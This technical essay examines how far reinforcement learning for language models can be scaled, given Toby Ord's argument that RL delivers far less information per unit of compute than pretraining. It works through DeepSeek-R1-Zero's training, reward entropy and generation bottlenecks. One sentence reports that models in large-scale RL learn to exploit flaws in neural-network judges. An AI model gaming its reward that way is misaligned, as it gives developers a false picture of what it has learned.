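# How far reinforcement learning can be scaled when each hour of training yields less information

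## How language models learn by prediction and by trial and error

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Training sets the billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that its behaviour depends on. Developers of the most capable models train them in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how existing text continues. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the training program adjusts its parameters to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. RL was much the smaller stage until 2024 but has since become very large. In September 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, pointed out a drawback of this shift in his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, which is that RL gives a model far less information to learn from than pretraining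 does.

### Learning by prediction

Pretraining requires only text. Given the sentence "The train to Leeds was late because of snow," the training program first splits it into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several, so a token averages about three quarters of an English word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. According to Ord's essay, OpenAI's GPT-3 has about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 has about 100,000.

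At every position in the sentence, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, using only the preceding tokens. After "The train to Leeds was late because of", it might give "a" and "the" the highest probabilities and "snow" a probability of 1 in 16. The next token in the text is "snow". Because the text contains the correct answer, nobody has to grade the prediction.

The usual measure of a model's error is how improbable it rated the right answer, expressed in bits. One bit is the information gained from learning the outcome of a fair coin toss. Four tosses have sixteen equally likely outcomes, so learning all four results gives four bits. In general, an outcome with probability q carries −log₂ q bits, so "snow", at 1 in 16, also carries four. Predictable outcomes carry less. If a coin lands heads 99 times in 100, learning the result of a toss yields only about 0.08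 bits on average, because the result is nearly always heads.

The program then works backwards through the model's calculations to find, for each parameter, which small change would have made "snow" more likely. It does the same for "Leeds", "late" and every other token in the sentence, and adjusts all the parameters accordingly. The hardware can process all the positions at once because the whole sentence already exists. Each sentence changes the parameters only slightly, but the changes add up over many sentences. Developers track their effect through the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

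The Chinese company DeepSeek has published unusually complete figures for both stages of training. According to the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a good deal of mathematics and code. After this stage, a model can therefore already produce plausible and sometimes correct solutions to many problems, an ability that RL depends on.

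### Learning by trial and error

In RL, the model receives a task, writes its own attempt, and gets a reward that depends on the result, without being shown the right answer for each token. One complete attempt, from prompt to reward, is called an episode (many papers say "rollout"). An earlier version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the process in detail for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model the company trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base by RL alone. Most developers first train the model to imitate worked solutions, but DeepSeek skipped that step because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try.

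One problem in the paper is good for following a single training step. It asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. Squaring both sides twice gives a fourth-degree equation with four real roots that add up to zero. But squaring introduces false solutions, and only one of the four roots satisfies the original equation, so the correct answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. A careless attempt that doesn't discard the false solutions gives 0.

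The model begins by writing 16 separate attempts. They differ because it draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so one attempt may check the roots while another does not. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long in the first part of DeepSeek's training and up to 65,536 later.

Next, a program compares each final answer with the known one. The model has to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that the program can find it. In the simplest form, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, as Science News explains in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. This is a verifiable reward, meaning one that an automatic check can set. For programming tasks, the check is whether the code passes a set of tests. DeepSeek added a second reward, of equal weight, for formatting the response properly. It did not reward the quality of the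 reasoning, so an attempt that reaches the right formula by chance receives the same reward as one that derives it. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek also chose not to use a second neural network as a judge because it had observed that models in large-scale RL learn to exploit the flaws of such judges.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The share of a model's attempts at a task that succeed is its pass rate, written p, and here the 16 attempts suggest a p of about 0.25. The program now compares each attempt with the group. This method, group relative policy optimization, comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper by Shao and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It gives attempt i, with reward rᵢ, the score

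Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Ignoring the layout mark, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 attempts had been right, it would have scored about +3.87 and the others about −0.26, so a rare success gets a stronger push. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average and the comparison gives the update no direction.

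The older standard method took its point of comparison from a second model, trained alongside the first to estimate how well an attempt was going. The second model was usually about as large as the first and needed a similar amount of memory and computation. Shao and colleagues replaced it with the group's average score.

Finally, the program updates the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and the tokens in attempts with negative scores less likely. Every token in an attempt receives the same score. If an attempt squares the equation correctly and finds all four roots, but gives a wrong answer in the last line without testing them, the update makes the correct steps less likely along with the error. Training separates useful habits from accidental ones only over many attempts, because useful habits appear more often in the successful ones.

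Two other terms in the formula keep each step small. One limits the benefit of changing an attempt's probability too far in a single update, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. DeepSeek also generated 8,192 episodes at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so by the last update the model was learning from attempts by a slightly older version of itself. This is close to on-policy training, in which the current version of the model generates the data it learns from.

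Each update used 512 episodes, 16 for each of 32 questions, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million episodes. During training, the model's average pass rate on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts also grew much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Both the score and the length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the token limit after about 8,200 updates.

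### Counting the compute

FLOPs and GPU-hours are two units for the computing used in training. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one GPU, the type of chip most developers use to train models. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek's supplement puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a GPU rents for $2 an hour.

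Converting chip-hours into operations requires knowing what fraction of their peak speed the chips reached. The peak speed of DeepSeek's chips is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, assumes that they reach 15 to 35% of this in pretraining but only 5 to 20% in RL. An hour of RL therefore tends to contain fewer operations than an hour of pretraining on the same machine. On those assumptions, the RL run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used between about 2 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² FLOP. Pretraining the base model took around 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per token for each parameter in use (37 billion for any one token). The whole rise on the AIME therefore took roughly 1 or 2% of the compute used in pretraining, possibly less.

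RL compute here means the compute used to generate episodes and learn from them. It excludes inference compute, which a developer pays for each time someone uses the finished model, and which grows with the length of the model's reasoning.

### From a small addition to a main stage

OpenAI drew wide attention to this kind of training on 12 September 2024 with its o1 model. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, against 12% for its earlier GPT-4o, and that o1's performance kept improving with more RL compute. RL added little to the cost of training at first. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), estimates that the total training cost of the first reasoning models was about 1.01 times that of the pretrained model alone. In June 2025, Dylan Patel and AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis,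 an industry research firm, still described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. The next month, xAI showed a chart that implied near-equal amounts of the two for its Grok 4 model. The software company Cursor later stated in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it had used more compute on post-training, meaning everything done to a model after pretraining, than on pretraining the base model.

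The most recent figures are SemiAnalysis estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, which Nathan Lambert (2026) showed in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last of 2026, post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55% of their compute, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are estimates, and the post-training and RL share includes some training that is not RL, but neither caveat could account for so large a change.

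### Ord's thesis

Ord argues that the most information a model can learn from an hour of training is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times lower for RL on long tasks than for pretraining. He also argues that multiplying RL compute by ten improves a model less than multiplying pretraining or inference compute by ten, and that further increases of this size will soon cost too much to be practical. He thinks models that get more of their training from RL are likely to lose breadth, excelling at the kinds of task their developers chose to train on but gaining fewer abilities that nobody planned for.

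Ord makes the first and third of these claims in the September essay, and offers the one about breadth as a hypothesis. The claim about returns comes mainly from his November 2025 follow-up, which is based on charts that OpenAI published for o1 and its successors.

How far reinforcement learning (RL) can be scaled matters for forecasting AI progress. Compute is one of the easier inputs to project, because chips and data centres take years to plan and build. Forecasters also need to know how much capability additional compute produces, and for years they could estimate this from pretraining. According to Ord, OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of about 1,000,000 between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and much of the progress between those models came from that alone. OpenAI later built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its improvements came from post-training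 and more RL compute, according to SemiAnalysis. Anthropic's figures also suggest that its models improved through training after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own index of capabilities, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

Progress also sped up over roughly the same period. The best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. Epoch AI places the change in April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But April 2024 is five months before OpenAI announced o1, so RL may not be the whole explanation. To the extent that RL does explain the speedup, a forecast that extends the faster pace assumes that a tenfold increase in RL compute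 will keep producing the gains it did when RL made up a hundredth of training compute.

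## How much information each unit of training compute delivers

Ord gets his factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 by estimating the most bits a model can learn from one token of pretraining text and from one token of an RL episode, then comparing the two. Information yield here means the most bits of training signal a model can receive per token, per FLOP or per hour of training.

### What one token of text can teach

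If a model has no information beyond its list of tokens, every token is equally likely to come next as far as it can tell. With GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, learning the next one therefore provides log₂ 50,000 bits, or about 15.6. With GPT-4's 100,000 tokens, it provides 16.6 bits. Ord uses 16. Larger vocabularies add little because the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of vocabulary size. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026), a paper on training models for tasks that have no automatic check, assumes 150,000 tokens and calculates 17.2 bits.

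This limit applies to the average. A token that the model gave a one-in-a-million chance carries 20 bits when it appears, but if the model's probabilities are accurate, such tokens are too rare to raise the average above about 16 bits.

A model soon learns that some tokens are far more common than others. If "the" made up one token in 32, seeing it would give only 5 bits of information, while a token that occurs once in a million would give about 20. Ord estimates an average of about 11 bits per token in ordinary text, where common tokens dominate.

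Context removes most of the remaining uncertainty about the next token. Only a few continuations are likely after "The train to Leeds was late because of", and a well-trained model can roughly predict which. Ord estimates that, given the preceding text, the next token carries about 3 bits at the end of pretraining and for most of the run before that.

OpenAI's chief scientist has since published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which allows a partial check. The losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a much later model, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that these numbers are averages of natural logarithms, so dividing them by 0.693 converts them to bits. This gives 1.4, 1.3 and 1.1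 bits per token, well under 3.

Ord's figure may still be right for web text. Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured these losses on material from its own codebase, and code tends to be more predictable than prose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new vocabulary it introduced with GPT-4o. When each token covers more text, it also carries more bits, even if the model predicts the text no worse. In any case, using 1 bit instead of 3 would only divide the ratios below by three.

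Ord does his own check using rough estimates for GPT-4. He assumes the model has about 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That gives about 3 bits of storage per training token. He is a little surprised that this is so close to the information available from each token, because a model would need that much storage only if it learned everything it could from every token. He guesses that waste in learning and waste in storage roughly cancel out.

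This is fairly weak support. Both inputs are round powers of ten, and either could be several times too high or too low. The storage figure also assumes about 30 bits per parameter. At 16 bits, a common precision, the answer drops to 1.6 bits per token. The check shows that GPT-4 had the capacity to store a few bits per token, but not that it used that capacity.

### What one pass or fail can teach

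In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the new information arrives at the end of the episode. The thousands of tokens the model has produced by then don't count as new information, even though the program will train on them, because the model wrote them itself. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by considering the attempts without their rewards. Each new attempt contains plenty of randomness, but nothing in it indicates which attempts the model should prefer. All the useful information is in the rewards, which can supply at most k bits for k attempts at a question.

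How close an episode comes to one bit depends on the pass rate, p. A pass carries −log₂ p bits and happens a fraction p of the time. A fail carries −log₂(1 − p) bits and happens the rest of the time. The average is therefore

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

When the pass rate p is 0.5, a pass and a fail each give one bit, so the average is also one bit, which is the highest it can be. When p is 0.1, a pass gives 3.3 bits but happens only one time in ten, while a fail gives 0.15, so the average is 0.47. The formula is symmetrical, so a task the model passes 99% of the time gives as little information per episode as one it passes 1% of the time. Ord notes that this could be a problem for developers who want to make a model highly reliable, if it has to keep practising tasks it can nearly always do.

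The remaining input is the length of an episode. Labs rarely publish this, so Ord estimates it from what is known about finished models. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, and the version released in May 2025 used about 23,000. He takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum for training on long reasoning. For longer tasks, he uses figures from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, counting what it read and wrote, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that about 1 million of those tokens were the model's own output.

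The table combines these lengths with four pass rates. Its last two columns show how many times more information a pretraining token, at 3 bits, can provide than an RL token.

| Pass rate p | Most bits per episode, H(p) | Bits per token, 10,000-token episode | Bits per token, 1,000,000-token episode | Pretraining's advantage, 10,000 tokens | Pretraining's advantage, 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
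| 0.5 | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 64,000 | 6.4 million |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 370,000 | 37 million |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.6 million | 260 million |

For 10,000-token episodes at the best pass rate, the ratio falls well within Ord's range. For million-token episodes, it is three times his upper figure, which is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. A ratio of 1,000 would require episodes of about 330 tokens, or 1,000 tokens if pretraining text yields one bit per token. Episodes that short do occur, and Ord expects that developers train on shorter reasoning before they move to longer reasoning. The width of his range therefore mostly reflects the variety of tasks rather than the margin of error around a single estimate, and developers move towards its unfavourable end as they train on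 longer tasks. Ord cites the software engineer Steve Newman's example of a model learning to run month-long projects, which would get a single bit of feedback from a month's work.

The table assumes that every reward is pass or fail. Graded rewards can carry more information, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them.

### From tokens to FLOPs

These ratios compare tokens, but developers pay for compute. The comparison would be unfair if processing an RL token took much less compute than processing a pretraining token.

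For a model with N parameters, reading or writing one token takes about 2N operations, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to calculate how to change each parameter takes about 4N more, so learning from a token of existing text takes about 6N in total. In RL the model must first generate the token, which adds another 2N and brings the total to about 8N. If the program also runs the text through a reference copy of the model, as DeepSeek's did, the total is about 10N.

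So an RL token takes slightly more compute. For a 10,000-token episode with a 50% pass rate, the ratio is 30,000 measured per token and 40,000 measured per FLOP, at 8N. Even if only generation took compute, the ratio would be at least 10,000. The rule of thumb also leaves out the compute for looking back over earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text, so it underestimates the compute for very long episodes. Ord assumes that a token takes the same compute in both kinds of training, which is accurate enough for an estimate this rough. RL compares even less well per hour, because generating text uses the chips inefficiently.

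DeepSeek's published figures let us compare pretraining with RL without guessing the length of an episode. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining could supply at most 4.4 × 10¹³ bits, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the RL run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the correctness reward could supply at most one bit for each of 5.3 million episodes, a total of about 0.7 megabytes, using between 2 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² FLOP. By these upper limits, pretraining could deliver 50,000 to 180,000 times as much information per FLOP as the correctness reward.

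That estimate is generous to RL because it counts a full bit for every episode. But it leaves out DeepSeek's separate reward for layout, which could at most double the total and would have added almost nothing once the model had learned the layout.

### Low pass rates

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel breaks the problem into two parts:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample.

The information gained per unit of compute is the number of samples per unit of compute multiplied by the bits gained per sample. A sample is one token in pretraining and one episode in RL. Most of Ord's argument concerns the number of samples. For a model with N parameters, a pretraining sample takes 6N operations and a 10,000-token episode takes 80,000N, so the same compute yields about 13,000 times fewer samples in RL. Patel thinks people have paid too little attention to the bits per sample, which can be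 tiny when the model nearly always fails.

Patel's example is an untrained model that has to give a one-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000, so its pass rate is 1 in 100,000. The model receives 16.6 bits if it is shown the right token, as in pretraining, but an average of 0.00018 bits per guess if it is only told whether the guess is right. It would need about 300,000 guesses to have a 95% chance of being right at least once.

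Going from there to a pass rate near 100% takes five tenfold improvements. Patel assumes that each takes about the same amount of compute, by analogy with the scaling laws for pretraining. During the first four, which raise the pass rate to 10%, an RL episode yields less than half a bit and usually far less. RL approaches pretraining in bits per sample only during the fifth.

Under DeepSeek's group scoring, a group of 16 attempts that all fail gives the update no direction. This happens to about 19% of groups at a pass rate of 0.1, 85% at 0.01 and 98% at 0.001. The entropy formula already accounts for these failures, but they make the updates noisy because the information arrives rarely and in large amounts.

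Several readers questioned Patel's assumption about equal steps. Scaling laws describe loss, and the error rate comes closest to following the same pattern, but only once the pass rate is fairly high. If each tenfold cut in errors takes the same amount of compute, then raising the pass rate from 0 to 90% takes as much compute as raising it from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%. RL would then get through the low pass rates quickly and run short of information at the high ones, since an episode yields only 0.08 bits at 99% and 0.01 at 99.9%. How much of its training RL spends short of information depends on how pass rates respond to RL compute, which can't be determined from a pretraining scaling law.

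Developers also start RL with a model that has already been trained. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average pass rate on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If every problem had matched that average, an episode would have yielded 0.62 bits at the start, 0.76 at the end and up to 1 in between, so the rewards would have been informative throughout. The actual yield depends on the pass rate on each problem. A model that always solves 16% of the problems and never solves the rest would have about the same starting average, but its rewards would provide no information. This is why developers choose the difficulty of tasks carefully.

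Patel's argument therefore applies most strongly to abilities that the pretrained model almost never shows. When the model already succeeds at a task sometimes, nearly all of reinforcement learning's disadvantage comes from episode length.

### When there are only two possible answers

Patel compared the information per sample from pretraining, −log₂ p bits at pass rate p, with that from RL, H(p) bits. The two are equal at a pass rate of 0.5, and above that RL appears to give more information than being shown the answer. Readers objected that this cannot be right. When a question has only two possible answers, being told "wrong" reveals the correct one, so the two methods must give the same information at every pass rate.

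Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. If the correct answer is B, the model receives −log₂ 0.1, or 3.3 bits, when it sees B in the pretraining text. In RL, it will probably answer A and be marked wrong. The model gave that result a probability of 0.1, so it also receives 3.3 bits. The same is true if it answers B and is marked right. If the correct answer is A, the model receives −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, from either method, whichever answer it gives in RL.

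If the model's probabilities are accurate, A is correct nine times in ten, and the average surprise is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.3, or 0.47 bits. This is H(0.1), and it is the same for both methods. The original comparison mistakenly compared the surprise of one outcome, −log₂ p, with the average over both outcomes, H(p). When both are averages, RL never provides more information than the other method.

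When there are more than two possible answers, marking a model's guess right or wrong gives it less information than showing it the correct answer, because a "wrong" mark doesn't identify which of the other answers is right. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, seeing the correct one provides 1.49 bits on average, while having its own guess marked provides 0.91. With 100,000 equally likely answers, a "wrong" mark rules out only one of them, and the figures are 16.6 and 0.00018 bits, as in Patel's example.

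The objection is right about the formula, but most of the conclusion still holds. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so telling a model the right answer could give it at most 10 bits, ten times the maximum of 1 bit from marking its attempt right or wrong. The disadvantage reaches a factor of 30,000 only when a pass-or-fail mark is compared with 10,000 tokens of text that somebody has already written. Such text may not exist for many of the harder tasks on which developers now use RL.

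### From a limit to actual learning

An information yield is the most information a training signal can carry, and Ord notes that a model may learn much less. One reason is that the signal may carry less than this limit. Sixteen attempts at a maths problem could in theory supply 16 bits, but attempts often end in the same few answers. If the 16 attempts give only three different answers, the marks can show only which of the three is right or that none is. Those four possibilities amount to at most 2 bits for the whole group.

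Pretraining falls short of its limit too. Some of the surprise in a text is chance. When someone writes "my favourite colour is", the next word is hard to predict, and learning it in one case does little to help predict it in another. On OpenAI's code, GPT-4's loss was equivalent to 1.3 bits per token, and the much later model's was about 0.2 bits lower. The remaining 1.1 bits may contain patterns that a better model would find, or may be mostly chance. Xu and colleagues introduced the term V-information in 2020 for the part of a signal that a given learner can use. Its premise, as *Verification with Transfer* (2026) puts it, is "that delivered information need not be usable information".

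In both kinds of training, a model may fail to store some of the information it receives, so comparing the two limits doesn't show how much each teaches in practice. Ord gets around this by comparing the limit for RL with what pretraining must have actually achieved. If GPT-4 had learned only one bit per million tokens, the limit for RL on million-token episodes, its 10¹³ training tokens would have taught it 10 million bits. That is 1.25 megabytes, about as much as the plain text of one long novel, or one bit for every 100,000 parameters. GPT-4 clearly knows more than that. For 10,000-token episodes the equivalent is 125 megabytes, and GPT-4 very probably knows more than that too. Pretraining could therefore be very wasteful and still teach a model more bits per token than the limit for RL.

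But this is still a count of bits, and some bits are worth much more than others. Hardly anyone needs a model to know the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, to use Ord's example, but whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task. Pretraining loss gives both kinds of bit the same weight. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss also does not depend on the RL stage, so it does not measure anything a model learns later.

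Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress pretraining loss does not capture. It covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved overall. Some of the 6.9 points will have come from RL, but they also include every other improvement made outside pretraining, such as better worked examples and longer reasoning during use.

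## Why long tasks cost hours as well as compute

Learning from a token of RL takes only about a third more operations than learning from a token of pretraining, but it takes several times longer. A model has to write its attempts one token at a time, which uses chips poorly, and many of the chips then stand idle until the longest attempt ends. Unless developers give rewards along the way, the model also can't learn from an attempt until it is over, and for very long tasks this sets a limit that more chips can't remove.

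### Writing one token at a time

A chip processing existing text can read the model's parameters from memory once and apply them to thousands of tokens together. When the model generates text, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read all the parameters again for every new token.

A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 64 gigabytes. A chip of the kind DeepSeek used can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, so it needs about 19 milliseconds to read all the parameters. It must do this for each token, which limits a single episode to about 50 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token, 64 billion operations, would take the same chip only 0.06 milliseconds at peak speed.

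Developers make up for this by generating many episodes at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for all of them. But each episode also has its own cache, a store of intermediate results for its earlier tokens, which the chip must also read. The caches grow with the episodes, so fewer long episodes fit in a chip's memory. According to *SortedRL* (2026), this constant reloading of parameters and caches is the main limit on generation speed. One round of generation for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

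Large batches also slow down each episode. Dylan Patel and AJ Kourabi reported in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that DeepSeek served its chatbot's users at only 20 tokens a second so that it could batch as many responses as possible. At that speed, a 10,000-token episode takes more than eight minutes.

Several teams have measured how much RL training time generation takes. In *RollPacker* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model training on 32 GPUs spent about 70% of each step writing episodes, 21 to 23% updating the parameters and the rest on rewards. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 84% of the time for a code model and 91% for a maths model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 tokens or more. Measurements from 2026 are lower, including an average of 65% for a small model in *SRT* (2026), 60 to 80% in *BatchGen* (2026) and 50 to 76%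 in *TAILROLL* (2026). However, the models, length limits and hardware differ too much to establish a trend.

Generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations in RL. If it takes 70% of the time and learning takes 22%, the chips perform operations about ten times more slowly during generation than during learning.

This widens the gap between RL and pretraining. Based on the figures in *RollPacker*, an RL token takes about 4.5 times as long as a pretraining token if the learning phase handles tokens about as fast as pretraining does. For 10,000-token episodes with a 50% pass rate, pretraining yields 30,000 times as much information as RL per token and 40,000 times as much per FLOP. Per hour, it yields about 140,000 times as much, or at least 330,000 times as much if generation takes 91% of the time.

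### Waiting for the longest episode

In the simplest arrangement, called synchronous training, the program can't begin a new step until every episode of the previous one is complete. Episode lengths vary widely, even within one batch. In the tests for *RollPacker*, three quarters of the answers were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the limit of 16,000. A GPU that gets only short episodes finishes early and then sits idle. In one step that *History Rhymes* examines, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

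The last few episodes in a batch can take most of the generation time. A typical batch in *BatchGen* has 256 episodes spread over 16 GPUs. The final eight or fewer, each more than 40,000 tokens long, take 30 to 80% of the generation time, and by then there is at most one episode for every two GPUs. An episode doesn't run much faster with a GPU to itself, because the GPU still has to read all the parameters for each token.

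*TAILROLL* separates the idle time into two parts. Some of it comes from sharing out the work unevenly, which better scheduling can fix. The rest comes from waiting for the longest response, and scheduling can't shorten that. It takes other methods, each with limits of its own:

- *BatchGen* spreads the last episodes over the idle GPUs, so that each GPU reads only part of the parameters, and uses less precise numbers. This saves 5 to 10% of generation time.
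- *SRT* takes advantage of the fact that a model's answers to the same question are often alike. Its earlier answers serve as guesses for the next several tokens, which the model can check in parallel. The method helps most when the model meets the same questions repeatedly.
- Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, cut long reasoning short. Somewhere between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, their program inserts a sentence telling the model that time is up and that it should answer now.

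A strict limit can also do harm. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually became unstable once 10 to 15% of episodes hit the limit before finishing. A limit that suits the start of training may also be too low later, because models tend to write more as they learn. In one run in *History Rhymes*, the average response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps.

### Learning from slightly outdated attempts

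Developers increasingly avoid the wait by running generation and learning at the same time. In this asynchronous training, some GPUs generate episodes continuously while others update the parameters whenever enough episodes have arrived. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 GPUs for generation and 16 for learning. After each update, the generating GPUs immediately received the new parameters and continued their half-finished episodes, so one version of the model might begin an episode and another finish it. This reached a similar final pass rate to alternating between the two phases but used less compute, mainly because the GPUs were idle less often.

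The method is already in use for released models. According to the technical report *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai trained its GLM-5 model this way on coding and search tasks because synchronous training left GPUs idle for long periods during long episodes.

The drawback is staleness. By the time the program learns from an episode, the model has changed since writing it, so the data is no longer strictly on-policy. Developers measure staleness as the number of updates in between, and usually set a maximum, which *DORA* (2026) calls K.

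The program can partly correct for this by reweighting tokens. If the current model is 1.5 times as likely to write a token as the old version was, the program gives that token 1.5 times the weight. Very large weights make the updates erratic, so developers cap them or ignore tokens whose weights fall outside a set range. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an AI agent spent ten days reproducing a published test of such a correction on a small and a large model. Both models collapsed without the correction once the attempts were too old, but remained stable with it.

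Too much staleness harms training even before a collapse. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), allowing a larger lag slowed the early learning of an 8-billion-parameter model. The paper distinguishes staleness that builds up while the model is writing an episode from staleness that builds up while the finished episode waits in a queue. Better scheduling can shorten the queue, but for long tasks most of the staleness probably builds up during the writing.

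In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how staleness interacts with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They trained small models with DeepSeek's group-scoring method and no special correction, and sent new parameters to the GPUs writing the attempts only once every S updates. The largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S, so doubling S roughly halved it. This makes sense if training becomes unstable when the model has moved too far since it wrote the attempts, because that distance depends on both the number of updates and their size.

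Lowering the learning rate doesn't always prevent collapse. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse, so a long period of rising rewards doesn't prove that a run is stable. *GAC* (2026) also reports frequent collapses at moderate to large staleness, and links them to successive updates that push the parameters in nearly the same direction. In synchronous training, the directions of successive updates are much less similar.

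Current recipes tolerate a lag of roughly 4 to 15 updates. Khatri and colleagues found that lag limits of 4 and 8 worked equally well, and used 8 for their largest runs. In DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, the lag reached 15 by the last update on each batch.

### How many rounds of learning fit into a training run

At 100 tokens a second, a million-token episode takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. A 90-day training run lasts 2,160 hours, so it has time for about 780 such episodes end to end. If each update has to use episodes from the current version of the model, the run can't make more updates than that.

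Asynchronous training relaxes this limit but doesn't remove it. If the program updates the model every ten minutes, a one-hour episode is six updates old when it ends, and a ten-hour episode is 60 updates old. To keep the lag on ten-hour episodes to eight updates, the program would have to update the model only once every 75 minutes, which is still about eight times as often as in strictly sequential training.

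| Time for one episode | Most sequential updates in 90 days | Most updates with a lag of up to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds (10,000 tokens) | 77,760 | 622,080 |
| 1 hour | 2,160 | 17,280 |
| 2.8 hours (1,000,000 tokens) | 777 | 6,220 |
| 10 hours | 216 | 1,728 |
| 30 days | 3 | 24 |

These figures exclude the time taken by the updates themselves, which limits training speed when episodes are short. Actual runs have used thousands of updates. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues on an 8-billion-parameter model had 7,400. DeepSeek's 10,400 updates for R1-Zero came from 650 rounds of generation, at about 18 minutes a round. The same 650 rounds would take nine months with ten-hour episodes and more than 50 years with month-long episodes.

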